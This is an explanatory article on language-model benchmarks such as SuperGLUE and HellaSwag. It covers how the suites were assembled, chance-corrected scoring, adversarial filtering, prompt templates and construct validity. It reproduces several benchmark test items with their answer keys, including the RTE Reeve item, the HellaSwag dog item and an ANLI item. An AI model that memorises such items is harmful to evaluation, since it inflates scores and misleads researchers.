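# Multi-task language benchmarks such as SuperGLUE and HellaSwag: what they measure and how task format affects the scores

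## What these benchmarks are and what their scores report

A language benchmark is a fixed collection of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure how well a language model handles a type of language task. SuperGLUE and HellaSwag, both from 2019, are among the best known. SuperGLUE is a suite of eight tasks whose scores are reported together. The tasks include judging whether one sentence follows from another and answering questions about a passage. HellaSwag is a single task of about 70,000 questions, in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a short description.

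Neither benchmark is a test for frontier models any more. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports that models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, and that the company, which hosts and ranks open models, replaced it with harder tests. But researchers who build and compare smaller models still use these questions. *MoME* (2026), a paper on a new memory component for language models, includes HellaSwag and two SuperGLUE tasks in its 22-task test suite.

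### Three sample items

An item is one test question with its context, any answer options and its key. The key is the answer the benchmark counts as correct, which is usually but not always the right one.

The RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) task in SuperGLUE tests whether a text supports a hypothesis. In one example from *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), the text is a news report that Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer at 44. The hypothesis is "Christopher Reeve had an accident." The correct answer is False because the answer must be based only on the text, which doesn't imply that he had an accident, although a fall from a horse did paralyse him in 1995. CommitmentBank, another SuperGLUE task, works the same way but adds a third answer for hypotheses that the text neither supports nor rules out.

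HellaSwag tests commonsense completion. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) give the example of a woman outdoors with a bucket and a dog that is running around to escape a bath. The task is to choose what she does next from four endings. In the correct one, she "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again". In the other three, she rinses the bucket with soap and blow-dries the dog's head, uses a hose to stop the dog getting soapy, or climbs into a bathtub with it. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers kept the ones that fooled another model.

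BoolQ, a reading comprehension task in SuperGLUE, pairs yes/no questions that people had typed into Google with Wikipedia passages. One question in *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) is "Have the San Jose Sharks won a Stanley Cup?" According to the passage, the team has reached the finals once, in 2016, and lost, so the reader has to infer that the correct answer is No. Clark and colleagues sorted a sample of questions by the reasoning they need and found that the passage directly asserts or denies the answer in only 38.7% of them.

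### Accuracy, and what guessing is worth

Most of these tasks are scored by accuracy, the fraction of items on which the model's answer matches the key. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) defines accuracy as average correctness over all the items, and adds that what counts as correct differs from task to task. A suite's overall score is an average over its tasks, which SuperGLUE weights equally.

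A model that guesses at random still gets some items right. The score it can expect is the chance level, 1/k for items with k options: 50% for RTE and 25% for HellaSwag. An accuracy of 70% therefore means different things on the two tasks. The usual remedy is to rescale accuracy *a* so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1:

corrected score = (*a* − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With two options, 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40. With four, it becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60.

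The formula assumes that a model answers a share *s* of the items correctly without guessing and guesses evenly among the *k* options on the rest. Its accuracy is then *s* + (1 − *s*)/k, and solving for *s* gives the corrected score. But a real model may be able to rule out some options without finding the answer. If it can rule out only two of the four endings on each item, it will guess right half the time, and its corrected score will be one third even though it guesses on every item. The corrected score is therefore better read as a scale whose zero is chance accuracy than as the share of items a model can answer without guessing.

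The correction can change a comparison a good deal. BERT-Large, a Google model that was the standard reference in 2019, scored 71.6% on RTE and 47.3% on HellaSwag, a gap of about 24 points. After correction, the scores are 43.2 and 29.7, and the gap is under 14 points.

When the number of options varies between items, researchers can correct for guessing on each item separately. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on audiovisual art, does this. On an item with k options, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1/(k − 1), which is −1 with two options and −1/3 with four. Random guessing therefore scores zero on average.

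The formula assumes that guesses are spread evenly across the possible answers. On BoolQ, always answering "yes" does better than that, because about 62% of the answers are "yes". The best model that Clark and colleagues trained on BoolQ alone reached 69.6%, which is a corrected score of 39 relative to the 50% chance level but only 19 relative to always answering "yes". Across SuperGLUE as a whole, always giving the most common answer earns an average of 47.1. BERT's 69.0 is 21.9 points above that baseline, and the human estimate of 89.8 is 42.7 points above it.

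The correction never changes which model is ahead on a single benchmark where every item has the same number of options, because it rescales all scores by the same rule. It can change which model has the higher average across several benchmarks, because it changes the weight of each benchmark, as Hugging Face describes it. The correction doubles every gap on a two-option test, increases every gap on a four-option test by a third, and leaves scores unchanged on a test where the model writes its own answer. Suppose model A scores 20 on a written-answer test and 60 on a two-option test, and model B scores 10 and 68. The raw averages are 40 and 39, so A leads. After correction, the two-option scores are 20 and 36 and the averages are 20 and 23, so B leads.

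Averages corrected for chance are now routine in some areas of the field. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares training datasets, introduced CORE, an average over 22 tasks with each task's score corrected for chance. *MoME* and *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) report the same kind of average. In the 2026 paper's description, HellaSwag counts as two of the 22 tasks because the suite runs it once with solved examples before the question and once without.

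### How a language model gives an answer at all

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes language models as systems optimised to predict the next word in a sequence. Strictly, they predict the next token, which may be a word or a piece of one. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a longer continuation follows by multiplication: the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on to the end. Researchers usually add logarithms instead, which comes to the same thing. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) writes the score of a candidate answer *c* after a prompt *x* as

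S(*c*) = Σ log P(*c*ₜ | *x*, *c*₁ … *c*ₜ₋₁)

If a continuation has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, its probability is 0.04 and its log-probability about −3.2.

For the dog item, a researcher can append each ending to the description, compute the ending's probability, and take the most likely one as the model's choice. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, which puts long endings at a disadvantage, so most researchers divide by length in some way. Alternatively, the prompt can list the options with letters, and the researcher compares only the probabilities of the letters. Or the model can write out an answer for a person or a program to read. Researchers use all three methods, sometimes more than one in the same paper. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities of whole endings on a story-completion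 task and the probabilities of option letters on two question-answering tasks.

The kind of model being tested also matters. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it treats a question as a document to continue and may follow an exam question with another exam question. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further, on tasks phrased as instructions or on conversations, so it will normally answer the question. In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing base models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) remark that choosing a letter from a list is not a natural task for pure next-token prediction.

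A base model and the instruction-tuned version made from it can score very differently. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, Hugging Face reported a chance-corrected score of 19.67 for the base version of Meta's Llama 3 70B and 4.92 for the instruction-tuned version. The company wondered whether the extra training had damaged the model's expert knowledge. It may have, but the scores would be the same if the model had kept all its knowledge and handled that particular prompt less well.

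### From fine-tuning to prompting

That ambiguity hardly arose in 2019, because researchers trained models on each task before testing them. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of BERT for each SuperGLUE task, continuing its training on a few hundred to a hundred thousand solved items from that task. For RTE, they joined the text and hypothesis with a separator and fed the pair to BERT. A small classifier on top turned BERT's internal representation into one of two labels. Zellers and colleagues similarly trained their HellaSwag models to assign a number to each pairing of context and ending, with the highest number for the right ending.

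The classifier could return only the permitted labels, and the model learned what those labels meant from the training items, so nobody had to phrase a question. Brown and colleagues counted 125,000 training items for BERT-Large across SuperGLUE.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, changed the procedure by testing GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, without altering its weights. They wrote each item as a prompt, the text that the model reads as input. In few-shot testing, the prompt begins with some solved examples, which zero-shot testing omits. For RTE, the prompt gave the text, then the word "question:", the hypothesis, "True or False?" and "answer:". The researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers or, for HellaSwag, of the endings. GPT-3 scored 78.9% on HellaSwag with no examples and 79.3% with several, against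 85.6% for the best fine-tuned model of the time.

Brown and colleagues wanted to avoid fine-tuning partly because it needs a labelled dataset for every new task. They also worried that a large model trained on a narrow set of items can pick up accidental regularities in them, so that its benchmark score "may exaggerate actual performance on the underlying task". Zellers and colleagues had already reached a similar view of BERT, tracing its near-human results on SWAG, HellaSwag's predecessor, to biases it learned during fine-tuning.

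Prompting removes those thousands of practice items, so the wording of the prompt has to convey the task. The Reeve item in GPT-3's template is "Christopher Reeve had an accident. True or False?" Anyone who knows about the actor's life might well answer True, which is marked wrong. The prompt asks whether the statement is true, but the task is to judge whether the passage supports it, so a model with more information about Reeve is at greater risk of this error.

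Brown and colleagues evaluated GPT-3 models on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. When they recast it as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with solved examples, GPT-3's score rose from 76.2% to 86.4%, while the score of the smallest model in the family fell by almost 20%. The examples and the layout changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but it shows that the same change in procedure can raise one model's score and lower another's.

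### What a score is evidence of

A format effect is a change in score caused by how an item is presented or scored while its content stays the same. Gu and colleagues give an example from published figures. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, most with four options, Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 60.2% on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 78.6% in Meta's own report. Both evaluations put 25 solved examples in the prompt. The leaderboard used the cloze format, in which the prompt omits the options and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to their texts. Meta used the lettered format, in which the prompt lists the options and the model picks a letter. Separate teams produced the two figures, so smaller differences in wording or choice of examples may account for some of the 18-point gap.

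Which of the two numbers measures the model's knowledge of school science is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where Kearns traces it to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. Psychologists needed it because they can't observe a personality trait directly and check a questionnaire against it. Kearns criticizes AI researchers for mostly reporting benchmark results as if they were the abilities themselves.

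A large review suggests that the habit is widespread. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts read the papers behind 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. In 21.1% of the benchmarks, models had to answer in a format that can itself be hard for them, so a low score could reflect trouble with the format. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement).

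Whether a score on SuperGLUE, HellaSwag or a similar benchmark is valid should be split into separate questions, because the evidence supports different answers to them. One question is whether the test items are sound, meaning that the answer marked correct is right and a careful reader couldn't defend another. People can check this without running a model, because it depends only on the items.

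Another question is whether the score depends on the named ability. In the dog item, one of the wrong endings reads "rinses the bucket off with soap and blow dry the dog's head", where the verbs do not agree. Even if the answer key is perfect, a model could rule out that ending by its grammar, without knowing anything about dogs or baths, and the benchmark would count the result as common sense.

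A score can also change with how the task is presented, as Llama 3 8B's did. A stable score is more useful, but stability alone doesn't establish whether a model has the ability being tested, since a model that spots clumsy endings may do so under any template. An unstable score doesn't rule the ability out either. The 18-point gap on ARC-Challenge could mean that the cloze format hid knowledge the model had, or that seeing the options let it pick answers it could not have produced.

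## How SuperGLUE and HellaSwag were assembled

### Why GLUE needed a successor

SuperGLUE replaced GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), which largely the same team had released a year earlier. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine English tasks from datasets that researchers already knew and considered hard. Each task involves a single sentence or a pair of sentences, for example deciding whether a line from a film review is positive or whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. To get a score, researchers uploaded their system's answers to a website, which ranked systems by the plain average of the nine task scores.

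In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) estimated human performance on GLUE at 87.1, which they called conservative. They took the majority vote of five crowd workers on each item, and the workers had learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. The best model's average GLUE score was 70.0 at the benchmark's launch and 83.9 on 24 May 2019. XLNet reached 88.4 in early July.

XLNet now averaged 1.3 points above the human estimate, but it was ahead on only four of the nine tasks. A large lead on one task can account for most of a gap that size. On the Quora questions, the best system in May scored 81.2 and the crowd workers scored 70.0, and that 11.2-point lead adds 1.2 points to a nine-task average. So XLNet's result is weak evidence that it understood English better than people do. But it left GLUE with little room for measuring progress, which was enough reason to replace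 it.

### How the tasks were chosen

Wang and colleagues kept the two GLUE tasks that were hardest for models, RTE and a set of pronoun puzzles called the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC). For the rest, they publicly asked language researchers for proposals and judged the roughly 30 they received by six criteria.

A SuperGLUE task had to test understanding of English text or reasoning about it. It had to be too hard for current systems but solvable by most college-educated English speakers, which ruled out medical notes and scientific papers. A program had to be able to score the answers in a way that agrees with human judgment, and some text-generation tasks failed this requirement. The task also needed existing public training data and a licence that allowed research use and redistribution. Finally, the team preferred simple inputs and outputs, so that researchers wouldn't spend their effort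 designing a special model for each task.

Because of the criteria on scoring and simple formats, the model chooses among fixed answers in all eight SuperGLUE tasks and never writes its own. A SuperGLUE score therefore reflects how well a model recognizes a right answer, which may be easier than producing one.

The SuperGLUE team rejected many proposed tasks because of their licensing or format. They tested both a fine-tuned BERT and people on each of the rest, then dropped tasks that people couldn't do without extensive training and tasks on which BERT came too close to people. On PAWS-Wiki, a set of sentence pairs with scrambled words, BERT scored 91.9% and the crowd workers 84%. On a task of spotting insincere questions on Quora, BERT scored 67.2 and people 66.7. The team also dropped a task of judging whether a search query is well formed, because people led BERT by only 88.4% to 82.3%.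 Among the eight selected tasks, the smallest gap between plain BERT and people is 10.5 points.

This filter guaranteed that BERT would trail people by a wide margin when SuperGLUE came out. That margin reflects the eight tasks chosen, but it is weak evidence of how far models were from human performance on language tasks in general, because the team had excluded tasks where BERT scored close to people. Wang and colleagues expected the remaining gaps to be hard to close. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) observed in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* that models had essentially reached human level on SuperGLUE about a year after its release.

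### The eight tasks

The last column of the table gives the scores of BERT++, the strongest baseline in the SuperGLUE paper. BERT++ is BERT with an extra round of training on a larger related dataset before training on the task itself. Wang and colleagues used this extra round for four tasks and reused the plain BERT results for the other four.

| Task | What the model decides | Possible answers | Training items | Test items | Metric | BERT++ |
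|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | The answer to a question about a passage | Yes or no | 9,427 | 3,245 | Accuracy | 79.0 |
| CommitmentBank | Whether a text supports a statement taken from one of its clauses | Three labels | 250 | 250 | F1 and accuracy | 84.7 and 90.4 |
| COPA | The cause or effect of an event | Two sentences | 400 | 500 | Accuracy | 73.8 |
| MultiRC | Which suggested answers to a question about a paragraph are right | True or false for each | 5,100 | 1,800 | F1 and exact match | 70.0 and 24.1 |
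| ReCoRD | Which name fills a gap in a statement about a news story | Names from the story | 101,000 | 10,000 | F1 and exact match | 72.0 and 71.3 |
| RTE | Whether a text supports a hypothesis | Two labels | 2,500 | 300 or 3,000 | Accuracy | 79.0 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | Yes or no | 6,000 | 1,400 | Accuracy | 69.5 |
| WSC | Whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | Yes or no | 554 | 146 | Accuracy | 64.3 |

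The SuperGLUE paper lists 300 test items for RTE, while the GLUE paper lists 3,000 for what should be the same data. For MultiRC, the SuperGLUE table counts the suggested answers to 456 training questions and 166 test questions.

WSC has the smallest test set and is a good example of the kind of task the team was looking for. In one item, Mark tells Pete lies about himself, and Pete puts them in his book. The next sentence is "He should have been more truthful." Grammatically, "he" could be either man, but a reader knows it is Mark because Mark told the lies.

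GLUE presented the same kind of puzzle as pairs of sentences. The second sentence replaces the pronoun with a name, and the model judges whether it follows from the first. For a long time no system did better than always giving the most common answer, partly because of an accident in how GLUE divided the data. The same first sentence often appeared in both the training set and the development set (the items researchers use to check a model while building it), but with a different second sentence and the opposite answer. A model that memorized its training items could therefore score far below chance on the development set. SuperGLUE's version keeps each sentence in only one set.

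Several tasks use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For MultiRC, precision is the share of the answers marked true that are true, and recall is the share of the true answers that the model marked true. Exact match gives credit for a question only if the model judges every suggested answer correctly.

F1 and exact match can differ widely. One MultiRC question asks whether a girl's sick friend recovered, and offers five answers, of which three are true. A model that marks only two of the true answers has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so its F1 on this question is 0.8, but its exact match is 0.

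### From task scores to one number

SuperGLUE's overall score takes two steps. Where a task has two metrics, their mean is the task score. The overall score is then the mean of the eight task scores. For BERT++, CommitmentBank comes to 87.55, MultiRC to 47.05 and ReCoRD to 71.65, so the whole sum is

(79.0 + 87.55 + 73.8 + 47.05 + 71.65 + 79.0 + 69.5 + 64.3) / 8 = 571.85 / 8 = 71.48

which Wang and colleagues report as 71.5.

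The choice of metric for a single task affects the overall score. With the same answers, BERT++ would score about 74 overall if MultiRC were scored by F1 alone and about 69 if it were scored by exact match alone.

Wang and colleagues weighted the tasks equally because they had no fair criterion for weighting them differently. But the tasks differ so much in size that a WSC item counts about 68 times as much as a ReCoRD item. One more correct answer on WSC adds 1/146, or 0.68 points, to the task's accuracy and an eighth of that, 0.086 points, to the overall score. One more fully correct answer on ReCoRD adds 0.01 points to the task's score and 0.00125 points to the overall score.

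This makes the total sensitive to chance on the small tasks. With 146 items and an accuracy near 64%, the standard error on WSC is about 4 points, or about half a point on the overall score. BERT's 64.3 on WSC is below the 65.1 a system would get by always giving the more common answer, but the difference is about one item.

Weighting the tasks equally also affects the gap between human and model scores. Human estimates for the eight tasks average 89.8, about 18 points above BERT++. WSC (pronoun puzzles) and COPA (short questions about causes), on which the human estimate is 100, account for 42% of that gap but contain less than 4% of the test items. A method that solved only these two tasks would therefore have looked like major progress in language understanding.

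Pooling all the items instead would have the opposite problem, because ReCoRD would supply about half of the score. For BERT++, the pooled average would still be within a point of 71.5, because its ReCoRD score is close to its average. The difference would be larger for a system that was unusually good or bad at ReCoRD.

Wang and colleagues kept the answers to the test items private and limited each user to two submissions a day and six a month. Otherwise a researcher could have submitted many variants of a system and kept the one that scored highest by chance.

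SuperGLUE also includes two diagnostic test sets that don't count towards the average. One, Winogender, tests whether a model's answers change when a pronoun changes from male to female. BERT gave the same answer to both versions in 97.8% of the pairs, but its accuracy was 51.7%, about what guessing would get. A model that gave the same answer to every question would score 100% on consistency.

### Why SWAG failed

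HellaSwag also replaced a benchmark, *SWAG*, on which models had nearly matched people, but its makers first tried to find out why the models did so well. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) had made SWAG's 113,000 four-option questions from pairs of consecutive video captions. The context is the first caption plus the subject of the second, and the correct ending is the rest of the second caption. In one example, a woman sits down at a piano on stage, and the correct ending is that she nervously puts her fingers on the keys.

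The wrong endings were hard to produce. When people write wrong answers, they tend to leave annotation artifacts, regularities such as favourite words or a typical length that reveal which answer is correct. So the team had a language model write the wrong endings and used a filter to remove the ones that were easy to spot. Humans scored 88%, while the best models of the time stayed below 60%. BERT appeared within months and scored over 86%.

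For the *HellaSwag* paper, Zellers and colleagues varied how many SWAG items BERT was trained on. With only 64 items, BERT beat ESIM+ELMo, an earlier model that had needed the whole training set to reach 59%. BERT needed more than 16,000 items to approach human accuracy. This was part of their case that BERT had learned biases in the dataset. BERT also did well without seeing the context. The training curve alone would be weaker evidence, since a model might also need thousands of items to learn a hard skill.

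A more direct test suggested that the problem was the model that had written the endings. SWAG's generator was an LSTM, an older type of neural network, and its filter was a group of small classifiers that used features such as length and common words. Zellers and colleagues ran the filtering again with BERT-Large as the filter. No matter how long they ran it, BERT-Large could still pick the real ending from four about 75% of the time. When they used endings from GPT, a newer OpenAI model from 2018, BERT-Large's accuracy fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected by chance. So the LSTM's endings were so unlike human captions that BERT could tell them apart no matter which ones were selected.

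### Adversarial filtering, step by step

Researchers built both datasets with a procedure called adversarial filtering. A generator writes wrong endings, and a classifier called the discriminator scores how likely an ending is to be the real one.

1. The generator writes many endings for each context (1,023 in SWAG). A few of them, such as nine, become the current wrong answers, and the others stay in reserve.
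2. The researchers split the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. They train the discriminator on the first part to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. On the second part, they look for easy wrong answers, meaning those that the discriminator scores below the real ending. They replace some of these (two per question in SWAG) with reserve endings that get a higher score.
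5. They make a new random split, train the discriminator again and repeat until its accuracy stops falling.
6. People check the result and remove wrong endings that are actually plausible.

If *f* is the discriminator's score, *x*⁺ the real ending and *x*ⱼ a wrong one, then *x*ⱼ is easy when *f*(*x*⁺) > *f*(*x*ⱼ). A reserve ending *x*ₖ may replace it when *f*(*x*ₖ) > *f*(*x*ⱼ). For example, if the real ending scores 0.8 and a wrong one scores 0.3, a reserve ending that scores 0.6 can replace the wrong one, even though it still scores lower than the real one. It may therefore take many rounds of replacement to make a question hard.

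The filter draws a new random split each round, so every question should eventually fall in the test part, and the final dataset should be hard however it is divided. If the discriminator always trained on the same questions, the filter might only produce a test set that is hard for a model trained on those questions.

But the procedure removes only the differences that its discriminator can detect. SWAG's small classifiers scored close to chance on the filtered data, and BERT then detected many differences that they had missed.

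### Building HellaSwag

For HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues used GPT as the generator and BERT-Large as the discriminator, which they reset to its original pretrained state in every round. They took contexts and real endings from ActivityNet Captions, which describes short videos of activities such as shaving or sharpening knives, and from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles.

WikiHow offered longer texts, so the team could choose how long the endings should be. After filtering, BERT-Large's accuracy was about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. Longer generated endings are easier to spot because the generator has more chances to make a mistake. These mistakes make it harder to fool BERT, but they also help people find the right answer, so the team chose two sentences as a compromise.

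At this stage, people scored 93.5% on the WikiHow questions and BERT scored 41.1%. On the ActivityNet questions, where the endings averaged 13 tokens compared with 41 for WikiHow, BERT was at chance with 25.5%, but people scored only 60%. Apparently many of the wrong endings that fooled BERT described things that could reasonably have happened next.

Human checking fixed this. Crowd workers saw the real ending with five generated ones, and the team replaced the generated endings that workers found realistic. After several rounds, human accuracy on ActivityNet was 94%. BERT's accuracy also rose, since some of the endings it had wrongly chosen were gone. The team then kept the 25,000 ActivityNet contexts and 45,000 WikiHow contexts on which workers were most likely to choose the real ending. High human accuracy was thus a condition for inclusion, much as a wide gap between BERT and people was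 for SuperGLUE.

In every HellaSwag item, a person wrote the correct ending and GPT, a 2018 language model, wrote the other three, so a system might score well just by distinguishing human writing from GPT's. Filtering against BERT-Large reduced that risk for models about as good as BERT-Large, but couldn't reduce it much for better ones.

### HellaSwag at release, and soon after

At release, human accuracy was 95.6%, again by majority vote of five workers. BERT-Large scored 47.3%, GPT 41.7%, and ESIM+ELMo, which had reached 59% on SWAG, 33.3%. BERT-Large's lead over the other models is a little surprising, because the filter had selected the endings to fool it. Zellers and colleagues concluded that a dataset built against BERT was also hard for every other model.

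HellaSwag's training set also leaves out some activities and how-to topics, and half of the test set comes from these. BERT-Large scored 49.7% on the categories included in training and 45.0% on those left out, while people did equally well on both.

BERT-Large chose the wrong ending for a passage from a WikiHow article on excuses for unfinished homework. The passage suggests blaming technology, such as a broken printer or a crashed computer. The real ending is that most people, teachers included, have had such problems, and BERT-Large gave it a probability of 29.1%. The model gave 61.5% to a nonsensical ending about flying at high speed on a plane and needing a traffic report, which also mentions a laptop failing to charge. The researchers suggest that the model matched the technology words and missed the point of the advice.

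Zellers and colleagues fitted a line through the scores and training compute of known models. They estimated that, without better algorithms or hardware, reaching human-level accuracy on HellaSwag would take a billion GPU-hours of training, or more than 100,000 years on one graphics card. A smaller experiment of theirs predicted later results better. They filtered WikiHow endings against BERT-Base and then tested BERT-Large, which has about three times as many parameters and reached 63%.

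The first baseline results on HellaSwag's public leaderboard date from 19 May 2019. On 25 July, Facebook's RoBERTa, which has the same basic design as BERT but more training, scored 85.2%. In March 2023, the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 95.3% with ten solved examples in the prompt, 0.3 points below the human score. The leaderboard closed to new entries in November 2024.

The scores on the two sources also changed places:

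| | ActivityNet | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 51.7 | 45.0 |
| RoBERTa | 74.6 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4 base | 90.1 | 98.0 |
| People | 94.0 | 96.5 |

WikiHow was the harder source for BERT-Large but is clearly the easier one for the later models. A likely reason is that its endings are longer. Two long sentences contain more of GPT's mistakes than one short phrase, which helps a model once it can detect them. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model is detecting absurd events or only odd wording.

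### Other ways to assemble a suite

SuperGLUE collects existing datasets, and HellaSwag uses machine-generated wrong answers. Other teams have taken questions from school and professional exams, accepted submissions from anyone, or started from a plan of what the suite should cover.

Hendrycks and colleagues built MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) from exams. Students collected 15,908 four-option questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and for graduate school admission. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with at least 100 test items in each. Exam writers had already produced the wrong options, so nobody needed to generate or filter them. Because the questions were freely available online, they may also be in a model's training data.

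Unlike SuperGLUE, MMLU was intended for models with no task-specific training, and its prompts included lettered answer options from the start. The overall score appears to be an average over items, so a subject with many questions counts for more than one with 100. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, with 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry. Crowd workers scored 34.5%, and "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" puts expert performance at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess. The human reference for MMLU is therefore specialists, each in their own subject, whereas for SuperGLUE it is mostly ordinary crowd workers.

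BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark) relied on volunteers. According to Kearns, 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks. Anyone could submit a task, and reviewers judged it by ten criteria (*Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023). Because the organizers planned to test models without fine-tuning, a task didn't need thousands of training items, and a specialist could write a small one alone. As a result, the tasks varied far more than those from SuperGLUE's call for existing datasets, and some were in languages other than English.

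The resulting collection was uneven, and researchers soon cut it down. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the rules behind BIG-Bench Hard, a popular subset. Its makers dropped tasks with fewer than 103 examples, with more than three subtasks, without human scores, or with a metric other than multiple choice or exact match. They also dropped every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater. This left 23 tasks, with 6,511 questions after sampling. Like SuperGLUE's similar filter, the last rule means that models start out behind people on every task, because the tasks on which they were ahead have been removed.

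*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, the paper that introduced HELM, argues against building a benchmark suite from whatever datasets exist, because such a suite doesn't show what it leaves out. It first lays out the possible uses of language models by task, type of text and language, then selects 16 core scenarios, each a dataset that represents one use. For each scenario, it aims to measure accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It reports measurements for 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and metric.

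HELM's core tasks differ from SuperGLUE's because HELM gave priority to tasks that users of a product would encounter. Textual inference is rarely one of those, so the core includes nothing like RTE or CommitmentBank. It does include BoolQ and HellaSwag, under question answering.

HELM was also meant to test all models in the same way. Earlier papers had chosen their own benchmarks, and before HELM each of the 30 models in the study had results for an average of only 17.9% of the core scenarios. Some well-known models had no scenarios in common. The team raised the average to 96.0% and gave every model the same kind of prompt, with five solved examples.

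A grid still has to be turned into a ranking of models. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, a smaller successor, doubted that metrics measuring different things should be averaged. They used the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on each scenario, averaged over the scenarios. This avoids the problem of unlike scales, but they acknowledge that it makes a model's result depend on which other models are included.

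Adding models to a comparison can change the order of two models by average win rate, even when their own scores stay the same. Suppose A beats B on the first two of three scenarios and loses on the third. With no other models, A's average win rate is 0.67 and B's is 0.33. Now add two models that lose to both A and B on the first two scenarios, and that beat A but lose to B on the third. A's win rates on the three scenarios are still 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.67. B's are now 0.67, 0.67 and 1, which average 0.78, so B ranks first.

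The project's *HELM Arabic* ranking (2025), from Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs HELM, reports a mean score instead. The centre put the HELM software into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to the software's documentation page, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

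## How a test question becomes a prompt and an answer becomes a score

An inference item in a benchmark file is a record with three fields: a premise, a hypothesis and a label, which is usually a number. A program has to turn that record into a prompt for the language model, then turn the model's output into an answer that can be compared with the label. Researchers choose how to do both, and two teams that start from the same file often choose differently.

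### One item from start to finish

ANLI is an inference benchmark with three labels: 0 if the premise supports the hypothesis, 1 if it neither supports nor contradicts it, and 2 if it contradicts it. In one item that Brown and colleagues print, the premise is a short biography of the Scottish politician Fulton James MacGregor, who is liaison officer to the health secretary, Shona Robison. The hypothesis is that he swears she is his best friend. The biography neither supports nor contradicts this, so the label is 1.

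A prompt template is a fixed text with slots for the fields. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, give this one for inference items:

If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?

A second, very short template produces the expected answer. It looks up the item's label in a list of words (yes, maybe, no), counting from zero, so label 1 becomes "maybe". With both sentences shortened, the prompt for the MacGregor item reads "If MacGregor is liaison officer to Robison is true, is it also true that MacGregor swears Robison is his best friend?" The grammar is a little off because the program pastes whole sentences into the slots. It also includes their full stops unless the template strips them.

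Brown and colleagues wrote the same item in the style of their RTE prompt but ended it with "True, False, or Neither?", so the label words are now True, Neither and False. They prefer meaningful words to numbers such as 0 and 1. This makes sense for a model that has only learned to predict text, because ordinary writing gives it no reason to connect "1" with an open question.

For few-shot testing, the program applies the template to other items, adds the correct label word to each, and puts these solved examples before the test prompt. One example might be a speech complaining that Congress has just widened a loophole, with the hypothesis that the loophole is now gone and the answer "False". After a line break or two comes the MacGregor prompt, with its answer left blank.

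The model now assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose that, after the yes/maybe/no template, "yes" gets 0.30, "no" 0.10 and "maybe" 0.06. The program compares only these three and takes "yes" as the model's answer. The correct answer is "maybe", so the item counts as wrong. The program ignores the remaining 0.54, which went to other tokens, perhaps a line break or the start of a longer sentence. This method always yields a valid answer, but it doesn't show whether the model would have produced one if it had generated text freely.

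The wrong answer may have little to do with the biography, because "maybe" is a rarer reply than "yes" whatever the question. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, measured this kind of preference by checking which label word a model favours when the prompt omits the question and the passage. On BoolQ, the GPT-3 models with 2.7 and 13 billion parameters favoured "yes", and those with 6.7 and 175 billion favoured "no". Such a preference still affects the model's answers when the passage is included, especially on items where the model is unsure.

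### The Public Pool of Prompts

Webson and colleagues needed many templates to train a model called T0 on a wide range of tasks written as prompts. They put out an open call, and 36 people from 24 institutions in eight countries contributed. The resulting collection, the Public Pool of Prompts, held 2,073 prompts for 177 English datasets at publication, an average of 11.7 per dataset.

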